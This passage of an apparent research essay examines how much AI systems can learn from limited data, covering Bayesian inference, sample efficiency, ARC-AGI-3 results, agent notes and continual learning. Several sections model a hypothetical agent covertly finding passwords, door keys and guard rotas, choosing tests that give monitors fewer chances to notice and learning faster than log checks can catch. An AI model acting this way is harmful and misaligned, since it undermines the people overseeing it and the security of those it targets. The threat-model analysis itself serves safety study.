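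Suppose general relativity takes 10 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, so the ideal reasoner starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. The apple looks the same under both theories, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still 1,024 to 1 after a million frames. To change them, the reasoner needs evidence on which the theories differ, such as telescope measurements of Mercury's orbit, which shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. If a good measurement of this shift is a million times as probable under general relativity, the odds become about 977 to 1 in its favour.

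Several readers replied that the prior might favour Einstein's theory. Newton's looks simpler to us, but it might not to a mind that finds curved space as natural as flat space. The physicist answered that relativity was a natural step for Einstein because he already knew a lot about light and electromagnetism. Another reader argued that the laws of physics have to allow for apples, grass and whoever built the camera, which rules out most simple alternatives. But the physicist had deliberately taken the post's apple and grass pictures from computer animations, and the code behind them contained neither theory of gravity.

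Yudkowsky's claim is still defensible if taken literally, because he said only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity. But an agent can't do much with a theory it thinks is probably false.

### What the data imply and what a reasoner can work out

A pseudonymous computer scientist made a different objection in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, also from 2023. Even if three frames contained enough information, a machine that started with no knowledge couldn't extract it. Ideas have to build on earlier ones, as calculating powers builds on multiplication, and each step takes computation.

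The post illustrates the gap with the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the necessary information, but with a couple of hundred cities, checking every route would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The example is weaker than it looks, because some methods rule out most routes without checking them one by one. In 2006 researchers used such methods to find the shortest route through 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every map, but clever methods can save an enormous amount of work.

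One reader suggested that a superintelligence could keep millions of theories in mind, whereas a person who always picks the simplest theory keeps only one. The author replied that the superintelligence would still have to come up with those theories, which takes computation or existing knowledge. The right built-in assumptions would help, but the author also counts those as knowledge that evolution, design or training had to supply beforehand.

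This is a good argument against a superintelligence that starts with no knowledge, but nobody is likely to build one. A language model has already been trained on physics textbooks, so it can explain general relativity without inferring it from observations. Its abilities then depend on which remaining gaps in its knowledge it can fill by reasoning.

### General laws and local facts

A general law leaves traces everywhere. Gravity affects apples, tides and planets, so removing one source of evidence conceals very little about it. Astronomers can work out what a distant star is made of from its light, because chemistry is the same there as here, but they can't tell where the islands are on a planet orbiting that star.

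The position of an island is a local fact, like a door code or the name of tonight's security guard. It could have been different under the same laws of nature. Only a few things depend on it, and an agent has to observe at least one of them to learn the position. Yudkowsky accepts this too. He says in *That Alien Message* that a reasoner can't learn anything about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it, and in *Complexity and Intelligence* that looking at the stars is useful for finding out where in the universe you are.

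A reader of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* brought up AlphaZero, which rediscovered some 400 years of chess theory by playing against itself. Everything about good chess follows from the rules, so AlphaZero only needed computing time. More self-play could not have revealed facts that don't follow from the rules, such as who won last night's game at the local chess club.

Many useful facts can be deduced in principle but may be quicker to find by experiment. For example, how well a new glue holds follows from the laws of physics, but calculating it may take longer than gluing two things together and pulling them apart.

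### A random key

Suppose a computer picks a key of 40 binary digits at random. There are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Nothing an agent has read or can deduce is correlated with the right one, so even a superintelligent agent has only one chance in about 1.1 trillion of guessing it on the first try.

After that, the time it takes to find the key depends on how the agent can test its guesses:

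| Way of testing guesses | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|
| A login page that allows one guess a second | 17,400 years |
| A copy of a locked file, at a million guesses a second | 6.4 days |
| A badly made lock that checks each digit separately, at one guess a second | Less than a minute |

An agent with the locked file already has enough information to identify the key, because only one key will open the file, so it lacks only computing time. The badly made lock reveals one bit with every answer, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can reveal on average. A login page that shuts after ten wrong guesses leaves the agent about one chance in 110 billion of getting in.

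If the agent reads an email that contains the key, it doesn't need to guess. A 40-bit key takes up only as much space as a five-letter word, so someone monitoring what the agent reads could easily miss it.

### A staff rota

Suppose an agent wants to know which of eight guards will be on duty each night. If the manager chose the guard at random, the agent would guess right 12.5% of the time and would lack log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information each night.

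The eight guards work in a fixed order, except that on 5% of nights the scheduled guard is off sick and any of the other seven is equally likely to step in. An agent that knows how workplaces run will suspect a fixed order from the start. There are 40,320 possible orders, so it needs about 15 bits of information in total to identify the right one, plus a little for sickness, instead of the 3 bits it would need every night if the guards were chosen at random.

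If nobody is sick, the agent sees seven different names in seven nights and can work out the eighth. From then on it is right 95% of the time, and the missing information falls to about 0.43 bits a night. A less capable agent might need several weeks to notice the pattern. But even the best reasoner has to watch for most of a week, and it still needs the day's sick list because the pattern doesn't show who will catch the flu.

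Much local information follows common patterns. People choose passwords they can remember, and companies set up their computers in similar ways. A knowledgeable agent can therefore infer much of what someone withholds from it, though rarely all of it.

### Experiments and guesses

An agent can also get information by trying things, such as attempting a login, calling the reception desk or test-running a program, even if it hasn't read any documents. An agent that works out a password "by itself" after 10,000 attempts has gained a small piece of information from each one.

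Better reasoners need fewer attempts because they choose more informative ones. Suppose one of a cable's 1,024 sections is broken. Testing the sections one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing whether a signal reaches the halfway point, then repeating this on the half with the fault, takes 10. Both methods gain the same 10 bits of information, but the second gives an onlooker far fewer chances to notice the testing.

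Whether anyone can notice the agent's experiments also depends on where it runs them. Password guesses at a login page appear in the owner's records, but guesses against a copied file don't. Physical experiments are harder to hide and usually slower.

The humans in Yudkowsky's story had to gather information too. Before they could build anything in the aliens' world, they explored the aliens' computer network and studied their psychology by talking to them. They also read a few of the aliens' physics papers, which described experiments the humans couldn't have done from inside the simulation.

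## How much experience people and AI models need

An ideal reasoner learns all it can from every observation. Real learners waste most of the information they observe, and language models seem to waste far more than people do, though the size of the gap depends on what one counts as experience.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. But the teenager has also spent 16 years moving around and judging distances, which is about 93,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. Learning to drive took either 20 hours or nearly 5,000 times as many, depending on whether the earlier years count as experience or as prior knowledge.

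Patel says that even on a generous count of a person's experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars. That comparison is a bit unfair, because new drivers crash a lot and robotaxis have to be much safer than that. The last improvements in safety probably take the most data.

### Charging for prior knowledge

The French AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this problem in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, summarises it as how effectively a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new abilities. In outline, for a given level of skill,

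efficiency = how far the test goes beyond what the learner has met ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over many tasks. A chess program that has played millions of games can be very skilled and still score badly. Chollet defines the quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

*tufazip* describes an entry to a contest to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. Anything needed to unpack the file counts towards the entry's size, including any prior knowledge built into the program. The entry came to 105.39 megabytes, including 4.33 megabytes of weights from earlier training. A large language model would predict the text better, but its weights would take up more space than the original billion bytes.

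Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI, is meant to limit priors instead. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

Researchers have approached these puzzles with very different mixtures of priors and data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network at all. Their program uses hand-written pattern-matchers to help it search for rules, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in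 the harder second version. It needed hardly any data because its designers had built in some of what a network would have to learn.

### Words heard and words read

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. A token, the unit in which models read text, averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 130 million tokens. Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, which over 18 years gives

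2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

He puts the training data of the most advanced models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If we take 100 trillion, the ratio to BabyLM's figure is

100 trillion ÷ 130 million ≈ 770,000.

With 10 trillion it would be 77,000.

Models can do some tasks well after training on only 100 million words of text. The best BabyLM entries, for example, can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones nearly as well as people can. But a 13-year-old also knows how to use a bus timetable and when a friend is joking, and models trained on so little text are nowhere near having that everyday knowledge.

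One objection is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, since the genome is too small to hold a trained network's weights. But even a prior small enough to fit in the genome can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. An infant who is inclined to watch faces, and who expects objects to stay put when nobody is looking, has far fewer possibilities to rule out. If evolution supplied priors like these, the gap between how much experience people and AI models need is real and comes from a compact design, much as Byrnes thinks.

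Another objection is that children also see, touch and try things. Patel guesses that including the senses would bring a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. That guess depends heavily on how one converts sights into tokens. Researchers estimated in 2006 that one human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years of waking hours, that is about 470 terabytes, compared with 400 terabytes for 100 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each.

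| What counts as experience | Person | Model | Model ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 13 | 130 million tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 770,000 |
| Words heard and read by adulthood | 200 million tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| Language and the senses by adulthood | About 100 billion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 1,000 |
| Raw data from one eye by adulthood | 470 terabytes | 400 terabytes | About 1 |

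The bottom row is too favorable to the model, because most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one second to the next. Patel adds that blind people are generally no less intelligent, so visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. He also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. This example is weaker, because signing is language too, and deaf children who get little language of any kind early on often have lasting trouble with language. Blind children also explore by touch and choose what to try next, which training on text doesn't allow.

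Models also learn far more subjects than any person does. If a university degree requires reading 100 books of 100,000 words each, or 10 million words, then a thousand different degrees would take 10 billion words, about 50 times what a person hears by adulthood. On this rough guess, breadth explains a factor of 50 out of 500,000 and leaves a factor of 10,000 unexplained.

Breadth also can't explain why models need so much training for a single skill. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Patel says the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. Companies also pay hundreds of experts per skill for examples and marking schemes, even for a skill like turning old documents into polished Word files. An educated person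 can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers.

### Would bigger models close the gap?

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the largest still have far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. Patel argues that size won't be enough, using a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text before any later training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. If a model gave two such tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04.

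The formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to their experiments and got 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

When developers divide their computing power in the best way between size and data, the term with N is about 0.82 times as large as the term with D. An infinitely large network would remove the term with N altogether. The term with D could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, which allows

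1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data.

Patel rounds this to 10, and concludes that people are on a different curve from today's models.

He is probably right that size alone won't be enough, but loss is an odd way to measure people. Language models are much better than people at guessing the next word, so nobody who has heard 200 million words has reached a modern model's loss. The formula also can't rule out that a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in some skill, such as learning from a few examples.

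### Learning a new game

A reply to Patel, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts his figures but argues that they measure "the wrong loop". Training a model is a separate process from a trained model learning a new task. A doctor may take 30 years to become an expert and one minute to learn a new form.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, tests this second kind of learning with simple turn-based games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the aim. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people took on their first try, and 100% means it matched the human baseline on every level of every game.

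| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, scaffold that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, scaffold that keeps its reasoning | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December result comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of the game.

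Much of the difference came from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense older material when the context window fills up. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six with these settings. Its weights were the same with and without them, so the low scores in July partly reflected a scaffold that made the model lose earlier information.

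Smaller models can do this too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open-weight model without internet access, and it scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The agents tried a few actions at a time and wrote down the rules they had confirmed, the ideas they had ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. They weren't trained on the test games, so everything they learned about a game was in their context and files.

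On these games, the best models now learn from about as little experience as people do, or less. This is strong evidence that language models can learn quickly. But the score counts only actions. It leaves out the pages of reasoning a model can write between two moves and the trillions of tokens it was trained on earlier, which Chollet's definition would count. The games are also small and show the result of every move immediately, unlike many jobs.

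### Patel's conclusion and his change of mind

Patel thinks AI can be useful even if its training is inefficient. If a person had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent developer, nobody would bother teaching them. An AI company can justify that much training because its model will be used in billions of sessions. He thinks this approach works better for common tasks, because the company can collect examples of them, than for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

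The companies are counting on automated researchers to fix the models' poor sample efficiency on the unfamiliar problems, as Forethought expects. One reader called this circular, since it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. Another answered that an inefficient search can still find an efficient method, which seems right to the extent that evolution did this. Language models may also need little new data to do AI research, if that research is mostly running experiments on computers.

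In November 2026 Patel changed his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. Models that still need trillions of tokens have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and they could make similar advances in AI research, so his forecast doesn't require the gap in training data to have closed already.

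### The fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), also published in November, reports how OpenAI's models had improved before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress when they agree on safety limits. OpenAI measured 13 models on internal code that it had kept out of their training.

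The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, a fall of 0.156 means that the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises by about 17% (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17), compared with about 2% a year under the old trend.

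Part of the acceleration may reflect how slow progress was before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, the acceleration is partly catching up and may not last. The measurements are also imperfect because the set of test code was small and, partway through, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens.

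In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the loss of the company's models has also fallen over time, but warns that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models. A company could therefore make a good deal of progress that doesn't show up in its loss curve.

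These curves can't show whether models have become better learners. In the Chinchilla formula, a model that learns as much from one token as its predecessor did from ten has a data term of B/(10D)ᵝ, the same as the predecessor would have with ten times as many tokens. To distinguish better learning from more data, outsiders would need to know how much data and computing power went into each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would help but still wouldn't distinguish a better algorithm from better text.

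Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better text from that of better training recipes. They trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared how much computing power each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Better text cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44.

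This supports Patel's suspicion that models have improved mainly because their data has improved. But the models tested were tiny by current standards, and choosing text carefully probably matters more for a small network, which has less capacity to spare for useless text. Patel and Han also think that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't show.

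Computing power is also different from data. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of tokens of training text, so a tenfold saving can come from less text, a smaller network or some of each. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the operations, but this doesn't mean Magic's model learned from a fiftieth of the text.

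### If learning became ten times as efficient

If AI systems needed a tenth as much data for any given skill, both in training and at work, the ratio between models and adults would fall from 500,000 to 50,000. Byrnes would probably be unimpressed if this came from tuning language models, but if it came from a new algorithm that learned more like people do, he would expect much larger gains soon afterwards.

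Reed would expect rapid progress in fields that already have some data. If developers have 10 years of recordings of a job and need 100, a model that can learn from a tenth as much experience solves their problem, but it doesn't help if they have no recordings. Slow feedback would still delay learning. A skill that takes 100 consecutive attempts of six months each would take 50 years to learn now and 5 years after the improvement.

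If agents needed a tenth as much experience to learn, the main difference for people who worry about what agents learn during deployment would be how quickly it happens. CodeBot, the Oxford group's imaginary programming assistant, could change as much in 18 days as it used to in six months, so even a monthly test might come too late. It would learn more from each user correction and each bad example. An agent that used to open 1,000 documents to master a subject might open 100, so someone checking its logs would have a tenth as many chances to notice.

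## Learning from context and learning by changing weights

How fast a deployed agent learns also depends on where the learning is stored. An agent with frozen weights can learn from the text in its context window and from notes that the scaffold brings back later. If a developer retrains the model on its own work, the learning is stored in the weights, where it may be deeper but people can't read it.

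### How attention uses an example

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it runs the contents of its context window through a stack of layers in a computation called a forward pass. Most layers include attention, which lets each position in the text collect information from earlier positions. The network computes a query for the current position, which roughly describes what information would be useful there. It also computes a key and a value for every earlier position. The key describes the information available at that position, and the value is the information it passes on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value reaches the current position.

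Suppose a stock list in the context reads "mugs K7, lamps R2, chairs D4, lamps", and the model has to continue it. Say the last word's query matches the three codes with scores of 1, 4 and 1. Attention turns scores into shares with the formula

share of code i = e^(score of i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the codes.

The three powers are about 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, so R2 gets 91% of the attention and the other codes get 4.5% each. The model writes R2. This works only if an earlier layer has already marked each code with the item before it. In 2021 Anthropic researchers found parts of real models that do this and named them induction heads.

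The weights hold a general procedure for finding the last time the current word appeared and checking what followed it, but they don't contain the code R2.

### Two accounts of learning in context

Looking up a code is simple, but models can also pick up a rule from examples. One account describes this as implicit Bayesian inference. The training text came from many sources with different conventions, so a model has to infer which convention applies in order to predict text well. If a file contains the date 03/04/2026, the model may initially give the month-first reading three times the probability of the day-first one. A later date of 25/03/2026 rules out the month-first reading, because 25 can't be a month, and the model then reads the earlier date as 3 April. It has chosen between two conventions it had already learned in training, and on this account it can't choose one that its training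 gave it no way to represent.

Another account compares learning in context to gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks, which changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same answer as one step of it. Suppose a courier charges $2 for a 1-kilo parcel and $4 for a 2-kilo parcel, and the model has to price a 3-kilo parcel. A tiny network that multiplies the weight of the parcel by a single number w, starting from w = 0, would take one step of size 0.2 to

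w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

and so predict 3 × 2 = $6. Simplified attention never computes w. It multiplies the new parcel's weight (the query) by each old one (the keys), uses the results to weight the old prices (the values), and adds them up:

0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = $6.

So a network with frozen weights can behave as if it had trained a smaller network on the examples in its context. The result shows what attention can do, mostly for simple problems like this one, but not that a large language model works this way when it picks up a house style from three memos. Both accounts could be partly right.

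### Notes, retrieval and skill files

All of this is lost when the session ends, so companies have built ways to bring back the useful parts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists the main ones. Retrieval searches a store of documents and puts the relevant passages in the context window. Chatbots summarise past conversations into a profile of the user. Coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and skill files hold procedures that an agent opens only when it needs them. When a long task fills the window, compaction replaces the record of hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens.

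*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that better versions of these methods could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The agent would finish each task by writing a few short notes that it always keeps in view, plus longer documentation that it can look up. Take a context window of a million tokens, with half of it reserved for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes fill the other half in

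500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the developer may have released a better model that can compress the old notes. An agent that writes only 1,000 tokens a day takes 500 days to reach that point.

Writing good notes is hard because the agent has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to do this by giving their notes to new copies, testing those copies on similar and unrelated tasks, and rewarding notes that are both useful and short. It acknowledges that models trained this way might write very dense notes that people struggle to read.

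### An experiment with bank customers

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much such notes help. Their agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customer. An agent could search about 700 policy documents. It succeeded at a task only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times, for a total of 388 conversations.

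The researchers compared agents that kept no notes with two kinds of agent that did. One kind heard after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. The other also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. Both wrote what they had learned as short rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and could search those rules in later conversations. In a further test, each model worked with the finished notes of the other and couldn't add to them. These were the average success rates:

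| Notes available to the agent | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Its own, from verdicts alone | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Its own, from verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Notes helped in every case, including when they came from the weaker model. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral did better than Sonnet did without any, and better than Mistral did with its own. Sonnet's notes were complete from the start, but that explains only part of the difference, because Mistral had a full set of its own notes by its fourth round and still solved only 23 of the 97 tasks (24%). Sonnet's notes were more useful because Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only 7 that Sonnet failed.

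Mistral learned much more from corrections than from verdicts. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without notes, it solved 22 at least once with corrections and only 5 with verdicts. An agent told only that it was wrong still has to find the right answer by chance. But after a success, the agent that received verdicts succeeded again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections.

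The agents seem to have learned to handle these particular cases rather than to be better at banking in general. Late in the first round, an agent already had notes from most of the earlier tasks. Yet first-round results were only slightly better than results without notes (9 tasks against 6 for Mistral with corrections, and 26 against 22 for Sonnet), and the differences could be chance. Tablan and colleagues think the gains were small because each task in the test depends on its own rule. They ran each condition only once, and their company sells the memory system they tested.

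The exchange of notes may matter more than the size of the gains in determining what limits dangerous agents, because information that one agent worked hard to get can improve a completely different model the same day.

### Can a frozen model learn how to keep learning?

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that neither longer contexts nor better notes can replace changing the weights. He thinks people who propose these substitutes confuse keeping track of information with building new knowledge. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a leading expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

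Byrnes asks readers to imagine a deep Q network, a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights as it goes. A transformer trains on a record of the program improving over a million steps and learns to predict each move. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to copy the kinds of play in that record, but not to keep improving over the next 10 million moves as the deep Q network would. To keep improving that way, it would have to work out, with its own weights fixed, what millions of further weight updates would have done to the other network.

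Solomonoff's ideal predictor could do this because it covers every possible program, including the Q network. A transformer is limited to what its forward pass can compute. Byrnes thinks the same applies to human learning. A model trained on text by people studying a subject can learn to write like a beginner or like someone with another month of study, but it doesn't learn the process by which the beginner improved.

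In a second thought experiment, developers train a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject. Each sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea to another, and nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. A student learns the subject because weeks of study change her brain, but the model's weights are the same on page 300 as on page 1. Byrnes thinks taking notes wouldn't solve this, because the notes would only add more text to the context window.

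The best reply came from a reader who accepted that a single forward pass has a fixed number of steps, but pointed out that a model can make many passes. It can write an explanation of a matrix that suits the way it reads, and later passes can build on that explanation. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing explanations that work. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors, within one pass, to a model that had not been trained on any linear algebra. The reader thought such a text might exist for a slightly better model. The reader also said that automating AI research may not require ideas that new, since models have already learned the relevant mathematics and programming.

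Another reader worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out models that do eight hours of programming in an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such work by recombining what they already knew, which isn't really learning.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest evidence is probably from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where models with frozen weights worked out unfamiliar rules by writing them down as they played. That supports the reader's claim that notes can carry learning forward. But the games use familiar ideas such as objects and counting, so the results provide little evidence about whether a frozen model could build a whole new science.

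For many harmful tasks, Byrnes's limit would hardly matter even if it is real. The layout of a company's network is new information to the agent, but it isn't a new kind of idea, so the agent can record it in a page of ordinary notes. The limit would matter more for an agent that had to invent a technology nobody has thought of.

### Eight ways of keeping up with change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods. Some change the model's weights, and others change only the text it is given. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

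In one test, the model learned three unrelated jobs in a row: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering questions about biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40%. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology, which shows that rewriting instructions can erase earlier learning even when the weights don't change. The banking agents had less of this problem because they stored each rule as a separate entry.

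Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting values. It retrained the weights but pulled the model towards its earlier answers at each stage.

That caution became a weakness when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly copies of Wikipedia and asked about facts that had changed and facts that hadn't, scoring answers from 0 to 1. The cautious method's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. According to the paper, the model was trying to blend new facts with what it had already learned, which damaged facts that should have stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring up to 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning improved on changed facts without this trade-off, with an average gain of 1.6 points.

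Reinforcement learning did badly when feedback was unreliable. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise in the next 30 days, learning from one year of reports at a time. The cautious method's accuracy on years it hadn't trained on rose to about 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning made the predictions worse, probably because a wrong analysis often led to a correct prediction and was rewarded.

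The most realistic test used a copy of Gmail and gave agents chains of dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. A playbook of written advice raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The small model couldn't complete any of those chains until the researchers trained it on recordings of a stronger agent. It then completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

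So written advice was enough for a model that already had most of the skill, while the weaker model needed training. Larger models with reasoning enabled may learn more from text than these models did, and the methods could rank differently for them.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps with one can damage another. For example, suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. After it learns a first task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2, both weights are 1. A new task requires the input (1, 0) to give 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero. The network now gets the new task right, but the input (1, 1) gives 4 instead of 2.

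Weights of 3 and −1 would have got both answers right. Training found the wrong solution only because it no longer included the old task. This is why developers often mix old material with new. Researchers first noticed the problem, which they call catastrophic forgetting, more than 35 years ago.

Another remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the old weights unchanged and trains only a small set of new ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for adjusting a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle manual.

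Sparse memory fine-tuning is more selective. The network has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few for each input, so training can change the slots that matter for a new fact and leave the rest alone. Jessy Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that after a model learned a set of new facts, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 89% with ordinary training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, which is still too large a loss if it happens every week.

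### Networks that update while they read

In test-time training, some of a network's weights change while it is in use. Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to an otherwise frozen model. The memory network stores surprising input by taking a small step of gradient descent, and it gradually discards older material. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that a version of Titans stayed above 90% accuracy on questions that required combining facts scattered across a million tokens.

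Nested Learning, by the same researchers, goes further and treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. An ordinary transformer has only two speeds. Its attention adapts at once but keeps nothing, and its weights never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, adds parts with speeds in between. The faster ones change every few passages, and the slower ones change rarely, which protects what the model already knows. In one test, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their context. An ordinary model lost most of its Manchu once the Kalamang material arrived, but one with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it.

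Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning isn't a breakthrough and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the data, and nobody has tested whether Hope can learn a new skill in a real workplace. The largest model trained from scratch with this design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have.

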